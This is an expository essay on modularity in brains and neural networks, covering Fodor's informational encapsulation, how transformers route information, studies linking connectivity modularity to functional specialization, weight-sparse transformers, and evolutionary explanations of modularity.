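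It also explains why Fodor thought convincing arguments against modularity "should be received with considerable gloom". He suspected modular systems were the only ones cognitive scientists had any serious hope of understanding. According to *The Central System as a Computational Engine*, he even thought the central system was probably not computational. Large language models make that harder to believe, since they are computations and routinely combine information from distant subjects. But his worry about understanding remains, because engineers can build such a system without knowing how it reaches its answers.

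### What a component of a transformer can read

A transformer processes text as a series of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a list of numbers, which starts as a code for the token itself. Each block of the model reads these lists, calculates something and adds its result, so each list is a running sum of everything written there so far. Write *e*ₜ for the code of token *t*, and *b*ₜ with a raised number for what a block adds at that token. When block 5 begins, the running sum at token *t* is

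$$x_t=e_t+b_t^{1}+b_t^{2}+b_t^{3}+b_t^{4}$$

An attention head in block 5, working at token *t*, can read the sums for tokens 1 to *t*. It can't read the sums for later tokens, because designers of most language models hide those sums so that the model learns to predict each token from the earlier ones. It also can't read the results of later blocks, which haven't run yet, or of other heads in block 5, which run at the same time.

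Suppose a model with 32 blocks reads the sentence "The *eel is on the orange", with each word as one token. A head in block 5 working at "*eel" can read the sums for the first two words, which are made up of 2 codes and 8 block results. By the end of the sentence, the model will have produced 6 codes and 192 block results. A human listener uses "orange" to fill the gap with a "p", but no component in any block can do that at "*eel", because "orange" comes later. A block-5 head working at "orange" can read the sums for all six words, which are made up of 6 codes and 24 block results, and could help identify the second word as "peel".

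The head reads only the sum of the contributions, so if block 2 adds 4 to one of the numbers and block 3 subtracts 4 from it, no trace is left for block 5. Each block also contains ordinary units that work on one token at a time. In the usual design, the units in block 5 read the running sum for their own token, including what the heads in that block have just added. They receive information from another token only if a head has brought it over.

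Depth also limits access to knowledge stored in the weights. If the link between peel and oranges is in the weights of block 20, block 5 can't use it. Block 5 can use only its own weights, which are a fair counterpart of Fodor's private database, and what earlier blocks have written. The limit is looser when the model produces text, because the word it chooses after block 32 becomes the next token, which block 5 can read. A model that writes out its reasoning can therefore pass conclusions from late blocks back to early ones, but only as words.

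None of these limits depends on subject matter. Suppose the first four blocks have written information about grammar, the user's mood and the price of wheat. The design gives a head in block 5 the same access to all three. The visual system as Fodor describes it, by contrast, is cut off specifically from what a person believes and wants.

Some models divide part of each block into groups of units called *experts*, and a small router selects which experts process each token. If the router happens to sort tokens by subject, the experts are domain specific. They still aren't encapsulated by subject, because each expert reads the whole running sum for every token it processes.

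Training can limit a component's access to information in ways the designers didn't build in. Suppose a running sum has just two numbers, 3 for grammar and 4 for wheat, and a unit gives them weights of 2 and 0. Its total is 6 whatever the wheat number is, so its weights cut it off from information about wheat. An attention head that pays almost no attention to one token still has access to it, because the head compares that token with the others and might rely on it heavily in another sentence.

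Even a weight of zero may not completely keep information out. Most large models rescale the running sum before a component reads it, for example by dividing every number by the root mean square of the list. Then (3, 4) becomes about (0.85, 1.13), and (3, 0) becomes about (1.41, 0). The unit's total is 1.70 in the first case and 2.83 in the second, even though the unit gives the wheat number no weight. In a list of several thousand numbers, a single number usually has far less effect.

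### Testing a component for encapsulation

If the whole running sum counts as a component's input, then every component of a transformer is encapsulated, because it can use only that sum and its own weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy avoids this trivial result for minds by not counting everything a system draws on as input. To test a component, a researcher therefore has to decide beforehand what its job is and which information belongs to that job. She then holds that information fixed, varies other information, and checks whether the component's computation changes.

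Suppose a component in block 5 seems to register whether a noun is plural, and its proper input is the noun phrase. A researcher writes one text about a family called Lark and another about a ship called *The Larks*, both ending with the words "The Larks". In the text about the family, the component's activity at "Larks" is 3.0. If it is also 3.0 in the text about the ship, the component has responded to the plural form and not to the earlier information that there is only one ship. If it is 0.8 instead, the component has used the earlier text and is not encapsulated.

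She has to measure the component's activity, not the model's answer, because the model might continue with "is" after the text about the ship even if the component's activity stayed at 3.0. A later block could make the correction. Similarly, a person with a ruler will say that the two lines are equal while one still looks longer. Fodor's other conditions also apply. She should avoid a famous ship, because the component's own weights might store its name, and she should use ordinary text, because garbled text might involve different components.

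An unchanged result is informative only if the information about the ship was available. She can check this by looking for another component in the same block, at the same token, whose activity does change. Even then, the component she is testing might have access to the information, but the information might be irrelevant to what it does. David Caplan raised this possibility about people in a commentary published with Fodor's summary. Most of what a person knows has no bearing on the grammar of a sentence, so a system with access to all of it would still look encapsulated most of the time.

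The best way to test whether a component is encapsulated is to try many kinds of information that ought to affect it. A researcher can also add the information directly to the network's running sum (the residual stream), more strongly than any text would, although a very strong addition may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. One clear change in the component's output shows that it isn't fully encapsulated. A long run of unchanged results makes encapsulation likely, but proving it requires showing that the weights or the design rule out any influence. For example, the design prevents later tokens in a text from affecting how the network processes earlier ones.

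## Whether one kind of modularity implies another

The four senses of "modular" allow twelve inferences from one sense to another. None of them is certain, because for each there is a possible system that is modular in the first sense but not in the second.

| A system can have | without | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anatomical modularity | connectivity modularity | Round cells fill the left half and star-shaped cells the right half, but every cell connects to every other cell. |
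| Anatomical modularity | functional dissociability | The cells lie in the same two halves, but reading and drawing both need every cell. |
| Anatomical modularity | informational encapsulation | A compact visual region receives fibres from a memory region and uses what they carry. |
| Connectivity modularity | anatomical modularity | Two densely connected circuits alternate along a row of cells. |
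| Connectivity modularity | functional dissociability | Two dense clusters each do half the work of both tasks, and every unit takes part in both. |
| Connectivity modularity | informational encapsulation | A single connection joins two dense clusters, and through it one cluster learns what the other has concluded. |
| Functional dissociability | anatomical modularity | Cells for smell and cells for taste lie mixed together, and a poison kills only the smell cells. |
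| Functional dissociability | connectivity modularity | Eight units that all connect to one another feed one output unit for reading and another for drawing. |
| Functional dissociability | informational encapsulation | A component that keeps a log reads everything in the system, and nothing else depends on it. |
| Informational encapsulation | anatomical modularity | Four cells scattered across the brain receive signals only from the eye and from one another. |
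| Informational encapsulation | connectivity modularity | The hidden units of a fully connected network read only the input and have no connections among themselves. |
| Informational encapsulation | functional dissociability | An early stage turns sound into words using only the sound, and every later process needs the words. |

Most of these examples are easy to picture, but the three without connectivity modularity need checking, because Q depends on the whole graph. If every cell connects to every other, as in the first example, no way of grouping the cells gives a Q above zero. The network for reading and drawing has eight core units and two output units. Every pair of units is connected except the two outputs, so the network has 44 of 45 possible connections. Splitting it into two groups, each with four core units and one output, puts 20 connections inside groups, compared with 22 expected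 by chance, so Q is about −0.05. No other split gives a Q above zero. Yet losing the reading output stops reading and leaves drawing intact, so two processes can be dissociable even if each has only one part of its own.

If a network has one hidden layer and every hidden unit connects to every input and every output, no way of grouping the units gives a modularity score Q above zero, but the hidden units still can't use anything stored in the output layer.

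The early-stage example is slightly less clear-cut. Some of the later processes may be able to fail alone, but the encapsulated early stage can't, because everything else depends on it.

In the extreme case where no connections run between two clusters, neither can use information held in the other, so each is encapsulated from the other. They still might not be dissociable. If the system gets every answer by adding their outputs, losing either cluster spoils every answer.

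These examples show that the inferences can be wrong, but not how often. A high Q could still be good evidence that a network's processes can fail separately, if this is true of most networks with a high Q. To find out, researchers need networks whose connections they control and whose functions they can measure.

### Two modules that need to share one bit

Béna and Goodman fixed how modular the connections in each of their neural networks were, trained the networks, and then measured how specialized the modules had become. The final version of their study appeared in *Nature Communications* in January 2025.

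Each network has two modules of 25 units. Every unit connects to every other unit in its module, and each module has a fraction *p* of the possible connections to the other. The modules are recurrent, so their units can exchange signals over several time steps. In the basic version, each module receives an image of one handwritten digit and has its own output. The correct answer is the first digit if both are odd or both are even, and the second digit otherwise. For 0 and 3, the correct answer is 3.

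The task is about as favourable to specialization as a task can be. Each module can recognise its own digit without help, and it needs only one bit from the other module, which is whether the other digit is odd or even. The digit's identity would take about 3.3 bits. A human engineer would probably have each module recognise one digit and send only the odd-or-even bit to the other.

### How many connections a high Q allows

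The formula for Q in these networks is short enough to derive. A module of *n* units has *n*² connections inside it, counting both directions and each unit's connection to itself. The two modules together therefore have 2*n*² internal connections, and another 2*pn*² run between them. Each module sends half of all the connections and receives half, so by chance a quarter of them would fall inside each module, or half in total. Then

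$$Q=\frac{2n^2}{2n^2+2pn^2}-\frac{1}{2}=\frac{1}{1+p}-\frac{1}{2}=\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1+p}$$

If *p* is 1, every unit connects to every other and Q is 0. If *p* is 0, the modules are disconnected and Q is 0.5, the highest value possible with two equal groups. To find how many connections a given Q allows, we can turn the formula round:

$$p=\frac{1-2Q}{1+2Q}$$

For Q = 0.35, *p* is 0.3/1.7, or about 0.176.

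| *p* | Q | Connections each way, modules of 100 units | Connections each way, modules of 25 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 10,000 | 625 |
| 0.176 | 0.35 | about 1,765 | about 110 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 1,000 | about 62 |
| 0.01 | 0.49 | 100 | about 6 |
| 0.0016 | 0.498 | 16 | 1 |

Researchers would normally call a brain with a Q of 0.35 modular, since the usual cut-off is 0.3. But two modules of 100 units each with that score have about 1,765 connections in each direction between them, which they use to exchange one bit.

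Q is also a poor measure of isolation, because near its maximum it is roughly ½ − *p*. Reducing the connections each way from 100 to one makes the channel a hundred times narrower but raises Q by only 0.01.

### Measuring how specialized a module is

Béna and Goodman used three measures of specialization. For *probing*, they froze the trained network and trained a separate one to name each digit from the activity of a single module. For *ablation*, they trained a new readout to name the digits from both modules together, then blanked out one module to see which digit became harder to name. For *correlation*, they kept one digit the same while varying the other, and measured how similar the module's activity remained.

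They rescaled each score so that 0 means no link between a module and a digit, and 1 means a perfect one. Suppose that a probe of the first module names the first digit correctly 91% of the time and the second digit 46% of the time. Guessing would give 10%, so these become 0.9 and 0.4, and the module's specialization is the difference, 0.5. A module that favours the second digit gets a negative value. With *F*₀ and *F*₁ for the two modules, the specialization of the whole network is

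$$F=\frac{|F_0-F_1|}{2}$$

If the second module mirrors the first, at −0.5, the network scores 0.5. If both modules favour the same digit equally, it scores 0.

The networks were only weakly specialized even when Q was above 0.4. Specialization rose sharply as Q approached 0.5, and all three measures showed a similar trend. Some of that sharpness comes from the scale, because the last hundredth of Q covers a wide range of connections. The relationship looks clearer when Béna and Goodman plot specialization against *p* on a logarithmic axis. Accuracy rose with the number of cross-connections, so the most specialized networks were also the least accurate.

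Dissociability requires specialization, so this result counts against both. If neither module specializes much in one digit, removing a module can't impair performance on one digit alone. The probing results also count against encapsulation. In the basic version, a module never receives the other module's digit as input, so if a probe can identify that digit from the module's activity, the information must have arrived through the cross-connections. The modules needed to send one bit but evidently sent much more. Training didn't discourage this, because the error score depends only on the answers.

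An earlier version of the study, *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021), used modules of 100 units and found little or no specialization at Q = 0.35. Two of its three measures, correlation and a kind of probing, began to rise only above Q = 0.49, where the modules share fewer than about 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction. The third measure, based on weight masks, rose from the start but stayed fairly low until Q reached about 0.4. The published version supports the same conclusion with smaller modules, but gives no threshold as extreme as 0.49.

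The 2021 version also reports a problem with probing. If the readout could use all 100 units, retraining it gave excellent results even when the module's recurrent connections were random and untrained. A module's activity carries so much information about the image that a readout can learn to identify the digit itself. To prevent this, Béna and Goodman passed each module's output through only five units, enough to identify a digit but too few to carry much of the image. Probes in larger networks call for care too, because finding information in a component doesn't show that the component computed it or that the network uses it. Their ablation measure has a related weakness, because it relies on a new readout and doesn't show how performance on the original parity task would suffer.

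### Inputs, resources and outputs

Béna and Goodman then varied the rest of the setup to find out what produces specialization. One factor is how separate the two inputs are. In natural images they often aren't separate, since a horse is more likely than a car to have a green background. When the two digits were often the same, the modules specialized less, because knowing one digit made the other easier to predict. They specialized more when they saw letters from two separate sets, which made learning to recognize one set less useful for the other.

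Specialization also increased when the modules had fewer units or fewer connections between them. The number of connections mattered most when each module received only its own digit. When both modules received both digits, specialization was much weaker and depended mostly on module size. It appeared at about the point where a single module became too small to recognise both digits. Modules large enough to recognise both specialized little, even with few connections between them.

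The arrangement of the outputs also affected specialization. In the basic version, the answer comes from the module with the more confident output, and often one module ended up producing every answer. That module needed information about both digits, so it scored low on specialization. The other module supplied some of that information, which is also a division of labour, but the three measures did not detect it because they compare only how strongly each module is linked to each digit. Specialization was stronger when both modules fed a single output, and stronger still when their signals first had to pass through a narrow layer.

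So the effect of a given Q depends on what input each module receives, how much it can do alone, and how the network combines the results. A graph of the connections between modules leaves out most of this.

### Specialization that changes over time

These measurements treat specialization as a fixed property of a module. Béna and Goodman also measured specialization at every time step, in networks whose modules had separate inputs and a shared output.

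With a steady image, specialization collapsed as soon as the modules began to communicate over many connections, then changed little. All the information in the image was available from the start, so further communication added little. With noisy images, each step brought new information, and specialization kept falling.

In another version, both images began as pure noise and the digits appeared at random times. When only one digit had appeared, the module receiving it specialized in it, and the other module began to specialize in it too, since its own image was still noise. Once both digits were visible, each module specialized in its own digit, and then specialization faded again. These shifts were faster in networks with more cross-connections.

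The connections didn't change during any of this, so a single value of Q describes a network whose modules might be specialized early in a calculation and entangled by the end. Removing a module early might have very different effects from removing it late.

### Networks with a cost for long connections

Different kinds of modularity can arise together if training penalizes long connections. In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) placed 400 recurrent units on a square grid and trained them on 20 tasks modelled on experiments with rodents and monkeys. The tasks share subtasks, so a unit could specialize in one subtask and serve several tasks. Besides the prediction error, the loss included a penalty on every weight and an extra penalty that grew with the distance between the units the weight connected. During training, the program could swap the positions of two units if this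 reduced the distance penalty.

Liu and colleagues then grouped the units by how much their activity varied during each task, and checked whether the groups were also clustered on the grid. They counted a unit as isolated if none of its eight neighbours belonged to the same group. The trained networks had far fewer isolated units than nearly all of 10,000 versions with the important units in random positions. Networks with no penalty, or with a penalty that ignored distance, were no more clustered than the shuffled ones. Results were similar on a harder set of 84 tasks, and the short connections did not reduce performance.

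The researchers penalized long connections, grouped units by their responses, and measured the anatomical modularity of those groups. They call the groups functional modules, but did not report removing one to see which tasks failed. The experiment therefore relates the units' locations to their responses, but does not show whether the groups are dissociable.

The swaps also complicate the result, because their effect is hard to separate from that of the distance penalty when comparing finished networks. A swap tidies the layout without changing what the network computes, whereas the distance penalty affects which connections the network learns.

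Jascha Achterberg and colleagues introduced a related method, spatially embedded recurrent neural networks, in 2023. Several of the same researchers worked on *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy* (Sheeran, Ham and colleagues, 2024), which describes the method in detail. The team gave each of 100 units a position in a three-dimensional box. The penalty multiplies the size of each weight by the distance between its two units and by their *communicability*, a measure of how easily signals travel between them by all possible routes.

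Sheeran and colleagues penalised distance and communication in these networks. They trained some to remember a goal and then choose whichever of two steps led closer to it. Others, built from units that fire in brief pulses as neurons do, learned to recognise spoken digits in English and German. In both cases, connectivity modularity, measured by Q, rose during training and ended higher than in networks with a plain penalty on the weights.

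However, Q also rose in the networks with the plain penalty. Their units had no positions that affected training, so anatomy played no part in making their connections more modular. Distance added a more predictable pattern. Midway through training, the correlation between a connection's length and its share of the total weight was −0.43 in the spatial networks, so longer connections tended to be weaker.

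The 2023 networks had a higher Q, but according to Sheeran and colleagues they also showed *mixed selectivity*, in which one unit responds to several kinds of information. A developer could find the clusters in such a network fairly easily and still be unable to remove one kind of information by removing a cluster.

Béna and Goodman point out that both methods needed more than a simple penalty on connections, with *Growing Brains* adding the swaps and Achterberg's method adding the communicability term. They still consider it an open question whether modular connectivity and functional modularity can arise together from simpler and more natural pressures.

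### Language models with a spatial layout

Researchers have since given language models spatial layouts too. *TopoLM* (2024) describes a transformer whose units have positions and which is trained with a spatial loss added to the usual text-prediction loss. Units with related responses formed clusters resembling those in recordings of the human brain, even though the model learned only from text. It scored slightly lower than an ordinary model on BLiMP, a grammar test, and about the same on GLUE, a collection of broader language tasks.

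*Topoformer* (2025) reports a similar result with a different constraint. It restricts units to local connections within each layer of a model like BERT, which learns by filling in missing words. Related responses clustered in every layer, without a significant loss of performance.

Both studies imposed a spatial constraint and measured whether units that respond alike lie close together. Such clustering is anatomical modularity, and it could make a model easier to inspect because a researcher would know where to look for related units. But the studies don't show what would fail if someone silenced a cluster, or what information a cluster can receive. A transformer with clustered units in each layer can still combine information from all of one layer's clusters in the next layer.

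### Sparse weights

Another approach limits the number of connections, regardless of position. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers at OpenAI to predict Python code while forcing most weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

A sparse network doesn't have to be modular. If each of 1,000 units connects to four randomly chosen partners, the network is very sparse, but it has no groups beyond those that chance produces. Gao and colleagues imposed sparse weights on their models, but not groups. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of components that kept the error low when every other component was frozen at its average activity. When sparse and ordinary models predicted code equally well overall, the circuits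 in the sparse models had about one sixteenth as many connections.

One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task includes two neurons in an early layer. One detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second to the position where the model must produce the closing mark. These components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them, so a compact circuit can still have many links to other parts of the model.

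Gao and colleagues also did the reverse test. They removed only the circuit, and the model became much worse at the task. The circuit is therefore necessary for that task, but this test doesn't show whether the model could still do other tasks without it.

Another of their circuits provides some of the best evidence for decomposability. The model's task was to close a list with one bracket or two, and its circuit estimated the depth by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far. Two opening brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 100 tokens they give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close a long nested list as if it were flat, and it did. Long nested lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability. By understanding one part, the researchers could predict how the whole model would behave on new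 inputs, without dividing it into dense groups.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers one at a time, far more than in ordinary models. In an ordinary model, the same weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

Sparsely trained models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. In harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several components that also did other things. It also isn't clear that a more complicated behaviour would have a circuit small enough for anyone to understand.

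### How far small networks bear on brains and large models

Béna and Goodman's toy networks are enough to refute the general rule that a high Q guarantees specialization, because the rule would have to hold there too, where the task divides neatly in two. But a network of 50 units is weak evidence about how often the inference fails elsewhere. Béna and Goodman accept that their setup might be too simple for some kinds of specialization to appear. They looked for it only in the two modules they had built, so they could have missed specialized groups that cut across both. They also used only one learning method. Their task needed only one bit of communication, which might exaggerate how few connections a network must have before it specializes.

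Brains differ from these networks in ways that could make specialization either more or less likely. They have to use cells and wiring sparingly, and in the toy networks scarcity encouraged specialization. But the things brains perceive are rarely independent, and the channels between brain regions can be very wide. The bundle that joins the two halves of the human brain contains roughly 200 million fibres, which are a tiny share of the brain's connections but could carry a great deal of information.

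The Q of 0.66 that He and colleagues found for the human brain is higher than the Q at which specialization appeared in Béna and Goodman's two-module networks, but the values aren't directly comparable because the maximum Q depends on the number of modules. With *g* equal modules, the maximum is 1 − 1/*g*, or 0.8 for the five modules He and colleagues found, and 0.66 is about 83% of that. In a two-module network, the same percentage gives a Q of about 0.41, at which Béna and Goodman found only weak specialization. This comparison is crude, because the brain's modules differ in size and He's edges are correlations, not fibres. Still, it gives no reason to think that the brain's Q is high enough for us to infer what its modules do.

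*Geometric constraints and cognitive inputs jointly shape emergent brain dynamics and topology* compares recurrent networks with functional MRI recordings and reports that only the spatially embedded networks predicted people's brain activity. The predictions depended on placing the regions at their real locations, so position seems to affect more than a network's appearance. But predicting a region's activity is different from predicting what a person could still do without that region.

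Large language models are further from these conditions. Most train without any penalty for distance, so the spatial networks are not evidence that an ordinary model would have the same clusters. At the same Q, the number of cross-connections also grows with the square of the module size. At Q = 0.35, two fully connected modules of 1,000 units would have about 176,000 connections each way. If the number of cross-connections is what matters, as it was in the toy networks with separate inputs, a moderate Q means even less in a large network than in a small one.

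But large models can have dissociable skills even when nobody imposes modules on them. Han and colleagues found this for language and reasoning by disrupting selected neurons. Researchers can use the same kind of test to check whether a skill can fail alone in a particular model, without first establishing that the model's wiring falls into groups.

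## What kind of modularity evolution and training select for

Predicting whether one model will have dissociable skills from tests of another requires a reason to think that training tends to make models modular. Biologists and philosophers have proposed several reasons why evolution would produce modular systems, but an argument can describe a pressure toward modularity in one sense while the evidence offered for it concerns modularity in another.

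### Goals that change but keep their subtasks

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon simulated the evolution of small neural networks with a "retina" of eight pixels, four across and two down. Some patterns on the left half counted as a left object, and some on the right half as a right object. When the goal was always to report whether both objects were present, the networks that evolved were not modular. When the goal kept alternating between "left and right" and "left or right", the networks evolved two modules, one for each half, and a small final part that combined their answers. Goals that change over time but keep the same subtasks are called *modularly varying goals*. Kashtan and Alon measured the networks' modularity with a version of Q adjusted for the scores of randomly connected networks.

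A simplified network shows why this might work. Suppose each of two modules outputs 1 if it detects its object and −1 if it doesn't. A final unit adds the two outputs and a constant *b*, and answers yes if the total is zero or more. With *b* = −1, the total is 1 for two objects, −1 for one and −3 for none, so the network computes "and". With *b* = 0, the totals are 2, 0 and −2, so it computes "or". Changing *b* is enough to switch between the two, so both modules can stay as they are. A non-modular network might need changes to many of its weights.

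The pressure therefore favours networks that a small change can adapt to a new goal, which is close to one use of decomposability, changing a part. It doesn't directly favour dense groups of connections, and it favours compact regions even less, since the units have no positions. The evidence, a Q score and a match between the modules and the subtasks, supports connectivity modularity and some functional specialization, but it doesn't show what would fail after damage. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) later studied the process in a model simple enough to solve with equations, and the model suggests why changing goals can also speed up evolution.

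The Safety Camp team tried to define modular variation exactly. In their definition, two goals vary modularly if some network does well on the first, another does well on the second, and the two networks differ only inside a single submodule. A reader pointed out that if a network needs only 10% of its weights, the other 90% can stay the same for any two goals, so even unrelated goals would count as varying modularly. The team agreed that this was a good objection.

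### The failed replication

When the team repeated the retina experiment, they got tangled networks with both the fixed goal and the alternating goals. They qualified their conclusion, saying the replication had "mostly failed", because they had skipped Kashtan and Alon's other experiment, which evolved logic circuits, and had used a simpler rule for choosing which networks became parents. But they also tried various mutation rates, selection rules and population sizes, and argued that an effect as general as the 2005 paper suggested shouldn't depend on such details.

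They proposed that repeated switching selects for networks tuned to that particular switch. Some tangled networks may happen to need even fewer changes than a modular one to get from "and" to "or". If the same switch happens over and over, evolution can find and keep those networks. The team suggested drawing each new goal from a large set with the same subtasks, so that the same goal would almost never recur. They also considered that their program might be unable to find modular solutions at all.

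Clune, Mouret and Lipson had already found in *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2012) that varying goals did raise Q on nearly the same task, although the effect was weak when the goals changed too slowly. So tuning to the switch doesn't always happen, and the rate of switching may matter. In a later post, the Safety Camp team still described the retina result as unreplicated. They asked for someone to check the logic circuits, and said that Kashtan was happy to share his original code.

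Simulations of gene networks give mixed results too. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010) argue that modularity can evolve without fluctuating goals. In their scenario, the same set of genes has to produce different patterns of activity under different conditions, such as in different parts of the body, and gain new patterns without losing old ones. Modules help by keeping the new patterns from obstructing the old. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, by contrast, the targets alternated, and modularity didn't increase under any combination of settings, even in a version where only half of the genes that make up the target were involved.

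Evidence from living things is also disputed. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* (Parter, Kashtan and Alon, 2007) found that bacteria from more variable environments have more modular metabolic networks. *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?* later questioned this. Even if the finding holds, it concerns connections between chemical reactions, which are very different from brains.

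### A cost on connections

Clune and colleagues were mainly interested in another explanation, that modularity is a side effect of selection for keeping connections few and short. They evolved networks on the fixed "left and right" goal in two ways. In one, networks were selected only for correct answers. In the other, they were also selected for a low sum of the squared lengths of all connections, although this sum counted only a quarter of the time. They ran each version 50 times, with 1,000 networks per run, for 25,000 generations.

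| Result | Correct answers only | Correct answers and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs in which left and right inputs fell into different groups | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with one unit that solved the left subtask and another that solved the right | 0% | 39% |
| Median share of the 256 patterns answered correctly | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations needed to switch from "and" to "or" | 65 | 3 |
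| Median generations needed to switch from "or" to "and" | 222.5 | 12 |

For the last two rows, Clune and colleagues started from networks that already had perfect scores and changed the goal once. The simplified network above helps explain how a switch could take only three generations. In their simulations, each unit's constant had a 1 in 24 chance per generation of changing by one step, with up and down equally likely. If a network needed one particular constant to go up by one step, about 20 of 1,000 copies would get that change in the first generation.

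They also searched for good networks at every combination of cost and Q. They found perfect ones throughout, including many with high cost and low Q, so selecting only for correct answers would not push evolution away from such networks. Among the lowest-cost perfect networks, though, lower cost went with higher Q.

Of the two checks on function, the first is still mostly a measure of wiring, because it divided each network into the two groups that gave the highest Q and tested whether the left and right pixels were in different groups. The second, a search for units that solved a subtask, is closer to a measure of specialization. Clune and colleagues didn't report damaging either module, but in the simplified "and" network, fixing the left module's output at zero would make the network output yes whenever it detected an object on the right. The right module would still work, and a researcher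 could predict the error exactly. If no connections cross between the halves, each module is also encapsulated from the other half of the image. A median Q of 0.42 doesn't guarantee either property, and in 44% of the runs the left and right inputs weren't in different groups.

### Cost without distance

Penalising the number of connections worked about as well as penalising their length. When Clune and colleagues penalised only the number, Q and performance were still significantly higher than with no penalty. When they kept the length penalty but shuffled the positions of the input pixels, the median Q was 0.35, not significantly different from the standard version. Selection had to favour networks with fewer connections, because it wasn't enough for mutations to remove connections more often than they added them, even ten times as often.

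Penalizing the number of connections can therefore produce connectivity modularity, but it doesn't favor placing connected units close together. Anatomical modularity needs a penalty that depends on distance, like the one on wiring in real brains. Even the main experiment isn't evidence that a tidy layout evolves, because the program placed each network's hidden units in the positions with the lowest penalty before calculating it. The neat left and right halves in the published diagrams are partly a result of this placement.

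Penalizing connections can also raise Q when a task has no separate subtasks. In one task, networks had to detect whether any four pixels were black, which requires information from the whole retina. Q was lower than on the ordinary retina task, but still higher with a connection penalty than without one. When Clune and colleagues generated networks at random and ignored what they computed, those with lower connection penalties also tended to have a higher Q. Some of the rise in Q therefore probably comes from having few connections, and a researcher who finds groups in such a network can't assume that each group has its own function.

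*The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) reports that a connection cost also leads to modules arranged in a hierarchy. Without the cost, hierarchy didn't evolve even when the task was hierarchical. Hierarchy also helped networks adapt to new environments when modularity was controlled for.

In press materials for *The Evolutionary Origins of Modularity*, Clune went further than the paper and said, "Without a cost, modules never form." But modules did form without one in his team's simulations with varying goals, and the paper says that several forces probably cause modularity. The Safety Camp team thought connection costs clearly played a part, but doubted that they explain modularity everywhere in biology, since it isn't obvious that they matter much for signalling molecules in bacteria. Connection costs are a more plausible explanation in brains,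 because nerve fibres use a lot of resources.

### Parts that evolution can change separately

Carruthers's argument from design, in *The Architecture of the Mind* (2006), starts from evolution in general and not from any particular cost. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Biological systems are designed systems that evolution builds up step by step.
2. Complex systems built this way need to be hierarchies of parts that work fairly independently and can be modified separately.
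3. The human mind is a complex biological system.
4. So the human mind is probably made of such parts throughout.

The first and third premises are fairly safe, if "designed" means only that natural selection did the designing. The second is more doubtful. Simon's 1962 article supports it with a story about two watchmakers, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. One assembles each watch in a single go, and the unfinished watch falls apart whenever a customer interrupts him. The other builds stable pieces of about ten parts and then joins them. If there is a 1% chance of an interruption at each step, the first watchmaker completes all 1,000 steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. The second completes a given ten-part piece with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%.

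Stable pieces make a watch much easier to build, but all its gears turn together once it is running, and removing one piece will probably stop it. The story is about pressure on how a system is put together, and we can infer much less from it about how the parts interact when the system works.

James Woodward and Fiona Cowie had raised a similar objection to evolutionary arguments for mental modules in 2004. For evolution to change one trait without disturbing another, the two must be fairly independent in their genes and in how they develop, but they needn't be separate components in the working mind. A person's hands show that one kind of independence can exist without the other. They are dissociable, since an injury can disable one and spare the other, but a mutation that lengthens the fingers will usually do so on both.

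Separate changes don't require encapsulation either. Suppose a mutation improves a bird's memory for where it has hidden seeds without changing its song. The memory system could still use everything the bird sees and smells, and what it has learned about thieves. There may be some pressure toward encapsulation, because a component that reads from many others can be disrupted when any of them changes. But evolution could protect that component without restricting what it can read, if the others kept sending their results in the same form even as they changed a great deal internally.

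This doesn't count against Carruthers, whose modules don't have to be encapsulated in Fodor's sense. His argument gives some support to the view that the mind is made of separately modifiable parts, and perhaps to dissociability. It doesn't show that reasoning has no access to most of what a person knows, because that inference wrongly applies Fodor's definition to Carruthers's modules.

### Arguments from efficiency

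The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argue that specialized mechanisms work better than general ones. Our ancestors repeatedly faced particular problems, such as finding food, choosing mates and detecting cheats. If a specialized mechanism solves each of these faster and more reliably, natural selection should have produced many specialized mechanisms. They also point out that success means something different for each problem. For example, it matters a great deal whether a potential mate is a close relative, but choosing fruit involves no similar consideration.

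This pressure acts on how a mind computes, so it avoids the objection to Carruthers's argument. But it directly supports only the claim that minds have specialized knowledge. Richard Samuels replied that one general mechanism could draw on a library of specialized information. Such a mind would have separate knowledge about mates and fruit but use the same machinery to choose both. Damage to that machinery would impair both kinds of choice, and nothing in the mind would need to be encapsulated.

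Even if a modular design works better, evolution may not reach it. Tosh (2016) tested this in *Can computational efficiency alone drive the evolution of modularity in neural networks?* An earlier study with McNally had compared networks with fixed designs and found the modular design less efficient than one of two tangled designs in networks of 25 units, but more efficient than both in networks of 145 units. Tosh then let the connections evolve in networks of 145 units. Each network had to respond to 100 of 256 input patterns and ignore the rest. In every generation, the ten best of 50 networks each left five mutated copies, and every connection between the inputs and the hidden units had a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching on or off.

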